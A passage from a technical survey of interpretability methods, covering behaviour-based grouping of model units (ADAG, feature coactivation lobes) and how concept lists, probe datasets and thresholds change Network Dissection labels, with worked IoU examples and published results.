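| Method | Silhouette score, 16 groups | Silhouette score, 64 groups | Opposed pairs, 16 groups | Opposed pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| k-means on joined lists | −0.06 | 0.02 | 14.4% | 10.3% |

An opposed pair is two units in the same group that push every candidate token in opposite directions. ADAG produced almost no such pairs, as expected, because its formula gives them a similarity of zero. Its groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means. With 64 groups, the standard deviation of group size was 0.39 times the average for ADAG and 4.16 times the average for k-means, so k-means must have produced some very large groups.

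The silhouette scores, which can range from −1 to 1, are less impressive. A unit would score 0.19 if its average distance were 0.81 to its own group and 1 to the nearest other group. Many units must therefore lie near a boundary, and a small change in the method could move them to another group. One variant of ADAG reached 0.27 with 64 groups, but 5.2% of its pairs were opposed and its group sizes were much less even.

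The scores also don't identify a natural number of groups. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the capitals questions and 256 for additions.

### Naming and testing ADAG's groups

ADAG describes each group twice, once from its average input profile and once from its average output profile. It generates several candidates for each description and keeps the one with the best simulator score. Another language model then condenses the two descriptions into a name of one to three words. If a group suppresses something, the name indicates this, as in "not[southern capitals]".

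On eight groups that people had made by hand, the automatic input descriptions scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 and 0.78), and the automatic output descriptions scored higher (0.81 and 0.65). But the expert may have been at a disadvantage, because ADAG could choose the best of 20 attempts and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote and scored the output descriptions.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and set each group's activations to zero in turn:

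| Group switched off | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | – |
| Capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas, 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |
| Oklahoma Tulsa | 96.5% | Texas, 1.8% |

The first two groups match the two steps of the reasoning. Without the capital group, the model gives the state instead of its capital. Without the Dallas group, it is less certain which state the question is about. Removing the suppressing group raises the probability of the right answer, as its name suggests. Removing most of the other groups, like "Oklahoma Tulsa", makes little difference.

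Groups with similar names did not always have similar effects. The names "Los Angeles California" and "Georgia Savannah" both pair a city with its state, but the model depended far more on the Georgia group. On a question with the answer "Sacramento", switching off "Los Angeles California" left that answer at 89.1%, compared with about 93% or 94% after most other ablations. On a question about Georgia, switching off "Georgia Savannah" reduced "Atlanta" to 5.5%, compared with roughly a third after most other ablations.

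The clearest mismatch between a name and its group came from Qwen3-32B. Ablating a group named "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%, while most other ablations left it above 99%. Arora and colleagues interpret the group as representing capitals in general. Searching the labels for units involved in the Texas question would probably have missed this group, but clustering found it and ablation showed that it mattered. Grouping units by behaviour still doesn't guarantee that the group's name will be accurate.

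### Arithmetic without ready-made names

Arithmetic is a harder test of grouping before labelling, because almost none of Patel and colleagues' label-based groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on a set of 10,000 two-digit additions and examined 18 + 24 in detail.

Many of the groups looked like parts of a calculation. One that ADAG labelled "sums near 42" was active mainly when the answer was about 40 or 140. Another was active when the answer was even. The researchers could see these patterns without relying on the labels by plotting each group's activity against the two numbers in the problem.

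The two results aren't directly comparable, because Patel and colleagues studied a different model and a different set of additions. Still, behaviour across 10,000 sums can reveal a pattern that web text doesn't.

But no single group was necessary for the answer. When Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled each group in the graph for 18 + 24, one at a time, "42" remained the most likely answer, with a probability of at least 70%. This fits earlier work suggesting that the model adds by combining many overlapping rules, none of which is necessary on its own.

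Smaller changes that don't affect the top answer are still informative. Switching off one of the groups for even numbers raised 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, while both stayed near zero after most other ablations. The group therefore seems to help rule out odd answers, even though it isn't essential.

### Features that are active in the same texts

A much simpler way to group units by behaviour is to put together those that tend to be active at the same time. Li, Michaud and colleagues (*The Geometry of Concepts*, 2025) did this with about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. Two features count as active together if both are active anywhere in the same block, so the groups reflect the subject or style of a passage more than the meaning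 of single words.

The number of shared blocks alone would be misleading, because two very common features will often coincide by chance. Of the five measures they tried, Li and colleagues mainly used the phi coefficient, which corrects for this. For features i and j, it is

phi = (both × neither − only i × only j) / √(i × not i × j × not j)

where each word stands for a number of blocks. Suppose that there are 1,000 blocks and each feature is active in 100 of them. If they share 80 blocks, phi is

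(80 × 880 − 20 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.78

If they share only 10 blocks, as expected by chance, phi is 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the two features agree, would give 0.96 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. This measure makes unrelated features look similar because both are inactive most of the time.

Spectral clustering on these values gave groups that Li and colleagues call lobes, by analogy with the brain. They could name the lobes without labelling individual features. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active, then checked what kind of document the block came from. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

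They then tested whether features that are active together also point in similar directions in activation space. Li and colleagues ran two tests:

- They clustered the features again, this time by the angles between their directions, and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled clusters.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features that it had not seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

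These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings agree. With 16,000 features, chance results vary so little that even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above the chance average.

The way sparse autoencoders work should also produce some agreement. Whether a feature is active depends on how well the model's activations line up with a direction, so features with similar directions tend to be active on the same text. Random directions lack this link, so they are a weak comparison. Still, the link between direction and shared activity was weaker in the model's first layer than in its middle layers, so it may partly reflect something the model has built up by then.

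Li and colleagues grouped the features by response alone and did not switch any off, although they describe the lobes as functional. With only two or three lobes for 16,000 features, the map shows which kinds of text the features respond to, but not how the model processes that text.

Grouping by shared activity can also miss features that are active almost everywhere. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) covers only features that are rarely active. In its preliminary tests, ablating the frequently active ones made the output incoherent, so a map without them omits features necessary for coherent output.

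### Choosing an order

Labelling units before grouping them suits a map of the whole network, because the labels don't depend on a particular task. Someone can describe every unit once and then search the descriptions for any topic. NeurFlow's groups are specific to one class, so covering ImageNet would take a separate run for each of its 1,000 classes. ADAG's groups are specific to a set of prompts. Tracing the 10,000 additions took about six hours on four graphics processors, and the resulting groups don't show how the model recalls capitals.

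Labels can also connect units that do the same job in different situations. Suppose a "Texas" unit appears only in graphs for questions about Texas and a "Nevada" unit only in graphs for questions about Nevada. ADAG gives them a similarity of zero because they never appear in the same graph. Grouping by label could put both under "US states", which would help someone looking for the step where the model identifies the state.

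Grouping by behaviour is better for explaining or changing how a network does a particular task. It can reveal a step that nobody thought to name and, if the clustering includes the units' effects, separate units that oppose each other.

There is little direct evidence on which order gives better groups. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their named groups with clustering because, they say, the field has no standard clustering baseline. Their answer-swapping test would work with groups from either order, so it could compare the two.

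## How the choice of concepts and probe data changes the labels

The same labelling method can produce different labels for the same network if the concept list or the probe dataset changes. The right concept may be missing from the list, too rare in the data, or present only alongside something else, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

### Missing concepts

When the concept set lacks the right concept, a unit can get the label of a related one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a unit that seems to respond to shops. ADE20k, the annotated image collection used in the paper, has no "shop" concept, so the unit gets a related label. The label threshold doesn't reliably prevent this, because a related concept may overlap with the unit's mask enough to pass.

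Short concept lists make the problem worse. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied Network Dissection to networks that read chest X-rays, using a list of only 14 concepts that covered diseases, parts of the lungs and medical equipment. In one network, 100 units passed the label threshold, so many of them had to share a label however much they differed. A unit that responds to something in the X-rays that isn't on the list either stays unlabelled or gets a wrong label.

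Khakzar and colleagues also calculated each concept's IoU only over images that contain it, so a unit labelled with a disease isn't penalised for being active on healthy lungs. They mainly wanted to compare networks, so individual labels mattered less, but a map of regions would need a stricter score.

Experts can name units freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), two radiologists and a medical physicist described what activated units in breast cancer networks. Many descriptions matched the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. One unit responded to the chest muscle, which the researchers could not match to any category in that vocabulary. Other units seemed to respond to both masses and calcium deposits, or had no clear connection with cancer.

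La Rosa and Gilpin replace human annotations with a segmentation model that outlines whatever concepts the user names. Someone who suspects that a concept is missing, such as "shop", can add it to the list and run the method again. For a scene network with 512 units, labels based on these outlines matched the units' strongest activations about as well as labels based on human annotations (average IoU 0.079 and 0.070, respectively).

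The segmentation model has to assign each pixel to the most likely concept in the user's list, so a missing concept can distort the outlines of the others. Adding a concept to the list also doesn't help an overlap score if the images contain no examples of it.

### Rare concepts

Network Dissection counts a unit as active on the 0.5% of positions where its activation is highest, however few examples of its concept the dataset contains. If the concept covers fewer positions than that, some of the positions counted as active must show something else.

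Suppose a unit responds most strongly to dogs and next most strongly to sofas. We label it with two invented datasets, each with 10,000 images and 100 positions per image, so the mask covers 5,000 positions in each. Every picture of a dog has 20 dog positions, and sofas cover a total of 10,000 positions in each dataset.

| | Dogs in 12% of images | Dogs in 0.5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Positions covered by dogs | 24,000 | 1,000 |
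| Part of the mask on dogs | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Part of the mask on sofas | 0 | 4,000 |
| IoU with "dog" | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| IoU with "sofa" | 0 | 0.36 |
| Label | Dog | Sofa |

Both columns show the same unit, which dogs activate most. It is labelled "sofa" on the second dataset only because that dataset has too few dogs to fill the mask.

Chance also affects measurements more when a concept is rare. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng simulated a concept that appears in one image per 1,000 and activates a unit 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 images would contain about one example of the concept. If it contains exactly one, the measured sensitivity must be 0 or 1, although the true value is 0.9.

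The researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so their "recall" (sensitivity) is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit, and their "precision" is the share of images activating the unit that contain the concept. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. In the simulation, estimates of recall and AUROC were much less accurate for this concept than estimates of precision or IoU.

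### Concepts that never appear alone

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of boats on water and no other pictures of boats or water. If a unit is active on exactly those 100 pictures, "boat" and "water" fit it equally well, each with an IoU of 1 over whole images. If the dataset also had 100 pictures of water without boats, and the unit were active on all of those too, the IoU for "boat" would fall to 0.5, while the IoU for "water" would stay at 1.

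Pixel-level annotations help separate concepts that appear together, such as a boat and the water around it, because the two cover different areas. They help less when the activation map is coarse, and they can't separate properties that always occur in the same place, such as an object's shape and its colour.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far accompanying features can stand in for a concept. They worked with directions in a layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, such as "horse":

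1. They trained a simple classifier to tell pictures with horses from pictures without them, using the layer's activations.

2. They collected pictures without horses that the classifier had wrongly called "horse".

3. They trained a second classifier using those mistakes as its examples of "horse".

4. They tested both classifiers on new pictures, half of them with horses.

The first classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, and the second were right 74% of the time despite being trained without pictures of the object they were supposed to detect. Guessing would score 50%. The two classifiers also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of the first classifiers' success therefore seems to come from things that often appear with the object.

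The experiment didn't test single units, but labelling a unit also relies on matching activations with annotations. A unit that scores high for a concept on ordinary photographs may be responding to the concept's usual surroundings.

### One network labelled twice

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of how much the probe dataset affects the labels. They used Network Dissection to label the units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the 365 scene types in Places365, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets belong to Broden and have annotated objects and parts.

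In a late layer, 123 units passed the label threshold on both datasets. The number of these units that received very different labels is 60 (49%) in the paper's main text but 69 (56%) in its appendix. The figures below use 69 because the appendix lists those units individually.

Both numbers depend on which words count as very different. In the full list, 24 units have exactly the same word under both datasets, and another 30 have words that Ramaswamy and colleagues treated as similar, such as "sea" and "water". They also treated "field" and "plant" as similar, but "car" and "bus" as very different.

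Some of the changes are hard to explain as differences in wording. Unit 239 is a "pool table" unit under ADE20k and a "horse" unit under Pascal. Unit 384 changes from "washer" to "bicycle". Seven of the 69 units are labelled "pool table" under ADE20k, and under Pascal they become "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tvmonitor". The 11 units labelled "bus" under Pascal have nine different labels under ADE20k, including "cradle", "bookcase" and "tent".

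Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, the same shares as in the invented example above. The datasets also differ in which objects appear together. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

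Polysemantic units could also produce these results. If unit 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, each dataset might reveal only one of these responses. To check, the researchers scored each of the 69 units for both of its labels on both datasets. Only 7 reached the label threshold of 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset. Unit 239 did not, scoring 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal.

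This suggests that polysemantic units explain few of the changes, but the check probably misses some. Eighteen of the 69 units have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 score exactly 0.0 for that label on ADE20k. The ADE20k labels for these concepts appear to be "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so a unit would score zero for "bus" even if it were active on every bus. A unit can also score zero because a dataset has hardly any examples of the concept.

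The experiment also can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the pictures, because changing the dataset changed both. To find out which matters more, someone could keep the pictures and change the list, then do the reverse. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Network Dissection on only one network, so the share of changed labels might be quite different in other networks.

Labelling directions instead of units doesn't avoid the problem. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained one direction on ADE20k and another on Pascal. Each direction detected its concept well on the dataset it was trained on, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09.

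### What happens to the groups

The main text of the paper lists ten units as examples, five with similar labels under both datasets and five with very different ones. We can sort them into broad categories, as someone making a map might:

| Group | Units, using ADE20k labels | Units, using Pascal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 9, 181 (plant) | 9, 181 (potted plant) |
| Furniture and appliances | 185 (chair), 239 and 446 (pool table), 318 (computer), 384 (washer) | 318, 446 (TV) |
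| Transport | 386 (autobus), 435 (runway) | 257, 386 (bus), 384 (bicycle), 435 (airplane) |
| Animals | None | 185, 239 (horse) |
| Shelters | 257 (tent) | None |

Only the plant group has the same members on both maps. The largest group on the ADE20k map loses three of its five units on the Pascal map, which also has an animal region that the ADE20k map lacks. Someone who wanted to switch off the network's "animal units" would switch off two units using the Pascal map and none using the ADE20k map.

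One way to measure the agreement between the two maps is to count the pairs of units that are in the same group on each map. The ADE20k map has 12 such pairs and the Pascal map has 9, with 4 pairs in common. So 17 pairs are grouped together on at least one map, and the agreement is 4/17, or 24%.

Another common measure also counts the pairs that neither map groups together. There are 28 of these among the 45 possible pairs, which raises the agreement to 32/45, or 71%. This makes the maps look much more alike, but most of the agreement comes from these pairs. Neither measure depends on the names, so units 185 and 239 count as an agreeing pair even though they are furniture units on one map and animal units on the other.

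These percentages only illustrate the method, since the ten units are not a random sample. Broad categories can also hide changes in the exact labels. For example, unit 446's label changes from "pool table" to "TV", but both labels are in the same category.

### Language models

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar effect in BERT, an early language model. They looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit, then repeated this with other collections of text. Unit 221 seemed to have a different simple meaning in each of three collections. People who annotated 25 units found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

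Random directions produced the same illusion. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special, or even that it represents the theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. If similar sentences lie close together in activation space, the top sentences along almost any direction will resemble each other.

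The choice of probe data affects every method that writes descriptions from top examples. If all the examples come from one kind of text, a description can score highly when a simulator tests it on similar text but fail on other text.

A more direct approach is to choose the words to test. *From Input to Output* (2026) puts candidate words into short templates and measures how strongly they activate sparse autoencoder features. For one feature, this revealed related words for places or locations in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. None of them appeared in the examples on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up such features.

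Testing more words isn't always enough, so the probe data also has to vary the surrounding text. Another feature stayed at zero for the whole vocabulary in the first set of templates, and became active only after the researchers added the word "Despite" to the context.

### What a guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng ask when a score measured on a sample can be trusted. They assume that the concept list is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from one distribution, meaning a fixed mix of possible images. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within r of its true score on that distribution. If the score is accuracy,

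r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

where |C| is the number of concepts in the list and n is the number of images. For IoU, calculated over whole images, n counts only the images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both.

With 1,000 concepts, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, every measured accuracy is within 0.023 of its true value. If only 500 of those images count towards the IoU, that score may be off by 0.10. Halving the error takes four times as many images. Despite its smaller error, accuracy isn't the better choice, because the sanity checks showed that it barely changes when a rare concept has many wrong labels.

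The theorem also guarantees that the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below that of the best concept in the list. If the right concept is missing from the list, the guarantee still holds, but it applies to the best of the remaining concepts.

To measure how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues use a bootstrap:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until the sample is as large as the original. The same image can appear more than once.

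2. Label the unit using this sample.

3. Repeat 100 times and count how often each label wins.

4. Starting with the most common label, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Report the whole set.

They tried this on three image networks with Broden as the probe dataset. The table shows how often the most common label won, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs:

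| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Labels that look definite on a map can therefore depend on which images were sampled. Network Dissection was the more stable method on two networks but much less stable than the other method on ConvNeXt. That may be related to Godfrey and colleagues' finding that ConvNeXt's units match concepts worse than random directions do.

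The bootstrap takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the reported set contains the right concept. It requires the right concept to be in the list and to have a clearly higher IoU than all the others. If the lead is 0.025, the error r has to be at most 0.0125. With 1,000 concepts and a 5% chance of error, that takes about 34,000 images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images, so an unrepresentative original sample affects every run.

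None of this resolves the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal. The "true score" in the theorem is the score on the distribution the sample came from, and the two datasets come from different distributions. In the dog and sofa example, drawing more images with the same proportions would make us more certain of "dog" in one dataset and of "sofa" in the other. Bootstrapping can't reveal the conflict either, because resamples of a dataset with few dogs also have few dogs.

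### Choosing probe data and reporting agreement

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. They propose measuring the resemblance by keeping the network's earlier layers, resetting the final layer, and retraining that layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. If the probe data cover everything the network learned to distinguish, the retrained layer should come close to reproducing those predictions.

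For the scene network, the retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A bird-recognition network reached 89.3% with test images from its own dataset. ADE20k therefore suits the scene network better than Pascal does, but it still leaves out a good deal.

If the probe dataset matches the training data, the labels can't separate concepts that always appear together. For example, if boats were always on water during training, they will also be on water in the probe dataset, and the labels can't show whether a unit responds to the boat or the water. A second dataset should therefore break up some of the usual combinations, with boats on trailers and water without boats. The matched dataset shows what activates a unit in normal use, and the second helps to identify which part of the picture is responsible.

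Generated pictures can provide some of this variety. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose several labels for a unit, generate new pictures of each and check whether they strongly activate the unit. One unit in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels from its top examples, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beard pictures and 0.98 for the coat pictures, so the beard label is probably wrong.

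In a late layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for labels from this method and 58% for labels from CLIP-Dissect, using the same images and word list. The comparison favours the new method because that method uses the activation rate to check its own labels. The test also measures the unit's sensitivity to the named concept but not its specificity. Ji and colleagues add that the generated pictures may reflect the image generator's training data.

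Anyone comparing labels from two datasets should first match up names such as "bus" and "autobus", then score each label on the other dataset too. It helps to publish the number of examples of each concept, so that readers can tell whether a unit lacks the label "horse" because it doesn't respond to horses or because the dataset has almost none. For the scene network, the report would list 24 of the 123 units as keeping the same label, 30 as receiving a similar one and 69 as receiving a very different one. Those 69 could be left out of the named groups, or shown with both labels, until a further test shows which label fits.

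## How the thresholds change the map

A map made with Network Dissection depends on two thresholds, even when the concept list and probe dataset are fixed. Bau and colleagues set the activation threshold at the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and the label threshold at an IoU of 0.04. Changing the label threshold only adds or removes labels, but changing the activation threshold can also replace one label with another.

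### The label threshold

Ramaswamy and colleagues published the scores of the ten example units that they labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal:

| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | Computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 185 | Chair | 0.077 | Horse | 0.153 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.071 | Airplane | 0.189 |
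| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 181 | Plant | 0.068 | Potted plant | 0.140 |
| 386 | Autobus | 0.067 | Bus | 0.200 |
| 384 | Washer | 0.043 | Bicycle | 0.201 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |

All ten units have an ADE20k label at the usual threshold of 0.04, but most of the scores are only a little higher than that. Here is what happens to the ADE20k groups as the threshold rises:

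| Label threshold | Units with a label | Plants | Furniture and appliances | Transport | Shelters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.08, no two units share a group, so the map has no regions left. The Pascal map doesn't change over the same range, because all ten of its scores are above 0.08. The same threshold can therefore be strict for one dataset and lenient for another.

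A higher threshold also doesn't settle the disagreement between the two maps. It removes "washer" and "tent", which conflict with the Pascal labels. But unit 446, which has the highest ADE20k score, is labelled "pool table" in the ADE20k map and "TV" in the Pascal map.

Bau and colleagues call their qualitative results "insensitive" to the label threshold, meaning that the ranking of networks stays the same, not that the same units keep their labels. Suppose one network has 120 unique detectors at a threshold of 0.04 and 40 at 0.08, while another has 80 and 25. The first network ranks higher at both thresholds, although it loses two thirds of its unique detectors at the higher one.

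Many units also score close to the usual threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied Network Dissection to late layers of five image networks. The average score of the winning label was between 0.03 and 0.05 in every network, so a small change in the threshold could add or remove many units.

Methods that don't measure overlap also need a label threshold. Oikarinen and Weng suggested a cut-off of 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect's similarity score, but that score depends on the word list and the probe images. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) therefore used each layer's average score as that layer's threshold when they labelled vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers instead of convolutions. With this threshold, about 310 to 330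 of the 768 units in each layer kept a label.

Having similar numbers of labelled units in each layer makes it easier to compare the kinds of concept across layers, which was the aim. But because some units always score above their layer's average, a threshold based on that average would put labelled units on the map even for a layer where every label fits badly.

### A ceiling on the overlap

The activation threshold limits which concepts a unit can match, however well it detects them. Let q be the share of all pixels that the unit's mask covers, f the share that the concept covers, and o the share that both cover. Then

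IoU = o / (q + f − o)

The score rises with o, which can't be larger than the smaller of q and f. Substituting the smaller of the two for o gives the highest possible score:

IoU ≤ min(q, f) / max(q, f)

With q at 0.5%, a concept can reach 0.04 only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. Anything rarer or more common than that can never become a label. If the mask covers 5% of the pixels instead, the lower limit rises to 0.2% and the upper limit disappears, because even a concept that covers every pixel could score 0.05. The table shows the highest possible IoU for masks of three sizes:

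| Share of pixels the concept covers | Mask covers 0.5% | Mask covers 5% | Mask covers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A perfect detector can get the wrong label as a result. Suppose sky covers 20% of the pixels in a dataset, and a unit is more active on every sky pixel than on anything else. With a mask of 0.5%, its score for "sky" is only 0.025. Now suppose that clouds, which also count as sky, cover 2% of the pixels and happen to make up a fifth of the mask. The score for "cloud" is

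0.1 / (0.5 + 2 − 0.1) = 0.042

The unit gets the label "cloud", although four fifths of its mask shows clear sky. If the mask covers 5% of the pixels and clouds still make up a fifth of it, "sky" scores 0.25 and "cloud" 0.17, so the unit is correctly labelled "sky".

These limits are simplified, because Network Dissection scores each concept only on images that have annotations of its kind. Both q and f should therefore be shares of the pixels in those images, where q may differ from 0.5%. For example, if a unit's mask covers 2% of the pixels in images with texture annotations, textures that cover between 0.08% and 50% of those pixels can pass. Enlarging the activation map to the size of the annotations can also change q slightly.

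The simplification matters less for colours, because every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names. An average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%, so a mask that covers 0.5% of them can score at most 0.055 against it. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can't pass the threshold.

### Labels that combine several concepts

Much of the research on activation thresholds uses compositional labels, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020. These join concepts from the list with OR, AND and AND NOT, as in "flower AND NOT dining room". In the earlier example of a unit that matched two concepts, A scored 0.136 and B scored 0.111. The label "A OR B" covers 30,000 pixels and shares 4,500 with the mask, so it scores

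4,500 / (5,000 + 30,000 − 4,500) = 0.148

A label that combines concepts can describe a unit more fully than a single concept, but it also reaches the label threshold more easily, because the best label of up to three concepts can't score lower than the best single concept. A threshold chosen for single concepts is too lenient for long labels. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) gives the example of a unit that responds to sports grounds. Its IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as its label grew to ten concepts, including "bullring", "tennis court" and "NOT railing".

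Finding the best combination is hard because there are so many of them. With Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts, three ways to join them and a maximum length of three, there are about 15 billion possible labels. The usual shortcut is beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best few, typically five.

2. Extend each of these with every other concept in every allowed way, and again keep the best five.

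3. Repeat until the labels reach the maximum length, then choose the highest score.

Beam search can miss the best label if the concepts that make it up score poorly at first. Until recently, nobody knew how often this happened because they couldn't find the best label to compare with. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced an algorithm that always finds it.

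For each unfinished label, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that the label could reach with further concepts. It discards a label if its highest possible IoU is below an IoU that another label is sure to reach. To calculate these limits, it treats pixels with one annotation separately from pixels with several. Two concepts never share a pixel that has only one annotation, so the algorithm can calculate the exact effect of joining them there. On the other pixels, it has to assume the best and worst possible overlap.

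La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on Broden, using the usual mask of 0.5%:

| Network | Labels where beam search missed the best | Average IoU of beam search's label in those cases | Average IoU of the best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The improvements in score are tiny, but in about three quarters or more of these cases, the two labels contained different concepts. The DenseNet-161 averages also fall on either side of 0.04, so the choice of search could determine whether a unit appears on the map. With a wider range of high activations, beam search missed the best label for 33% of 50 DenseNet-161 units.

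Beam search and the optimal search sometimes give labels with the same score and the same concepts but different meanings. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

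The guarantee applies to one probe dataset, one set of allowed combinations and one activation threshold. A lead of 0.004 might easily disappear with a different sample of images. These near ties are a reason to list the runners-up beside the winning label on a map, whichever search method produced it.

The optimal search is also slow, taking about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, compared with two minutes for a beam search that uses some of the same estimates. At that rate, a layer of 512 units would take about a month without parallel processing. The optimal search can be even slower for units that score below 0.04, because many combinations fit them equally badly. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest starting with beam search and running the optimal search only on the units that seem interpretable.

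### Lowering the activation threshold

La Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of the activation threshold on 100 random units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They gave the units compositional labels using the top 0.5% of activations, then widened the range in steps to the top 50%. As the range widened, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. Zhou and colleagues had also found that a looser threshold produced more general labels.

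The researchers then widened the range from the other end, starting with the lowest 0.5% of activations above zero. This also changed the mix of labels, but differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that widening the range from the top mainly reduced the share of scene labels, while widening it from the bottom reduced the share of object labels.

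La Rosa and colleagues explain these results by proposing that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. They considered a simpler explanation, that larger masks favour larger concepts, and rejected it for three reasons:

- A larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts, so it should not favour large ones.
- Colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their shares of the labels moved in opposite directions.
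- Ranges of the same width gave different labels at the top and at the bottom.

The first two reasons are weak. Once a mask is larger than a concept, enlarging the mask further lowers the highest IoU that the concept can reach. Average areas can also mislead if they don't account for how many images contain the concept. In Broden, colours appear in far more images than most objects, so a colour can cover far more of the dataset even when its patches are no larger. The limit on IoU therefore predicts at least some of the move towards colours.

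The third reason is much stronger because two ranges of the same width produce masks of about the same size, so size can't explain why their labels differ. Both effects probably contribute, and a sweep from the top alone can't separate them.

### Splitting the activations into five ranges

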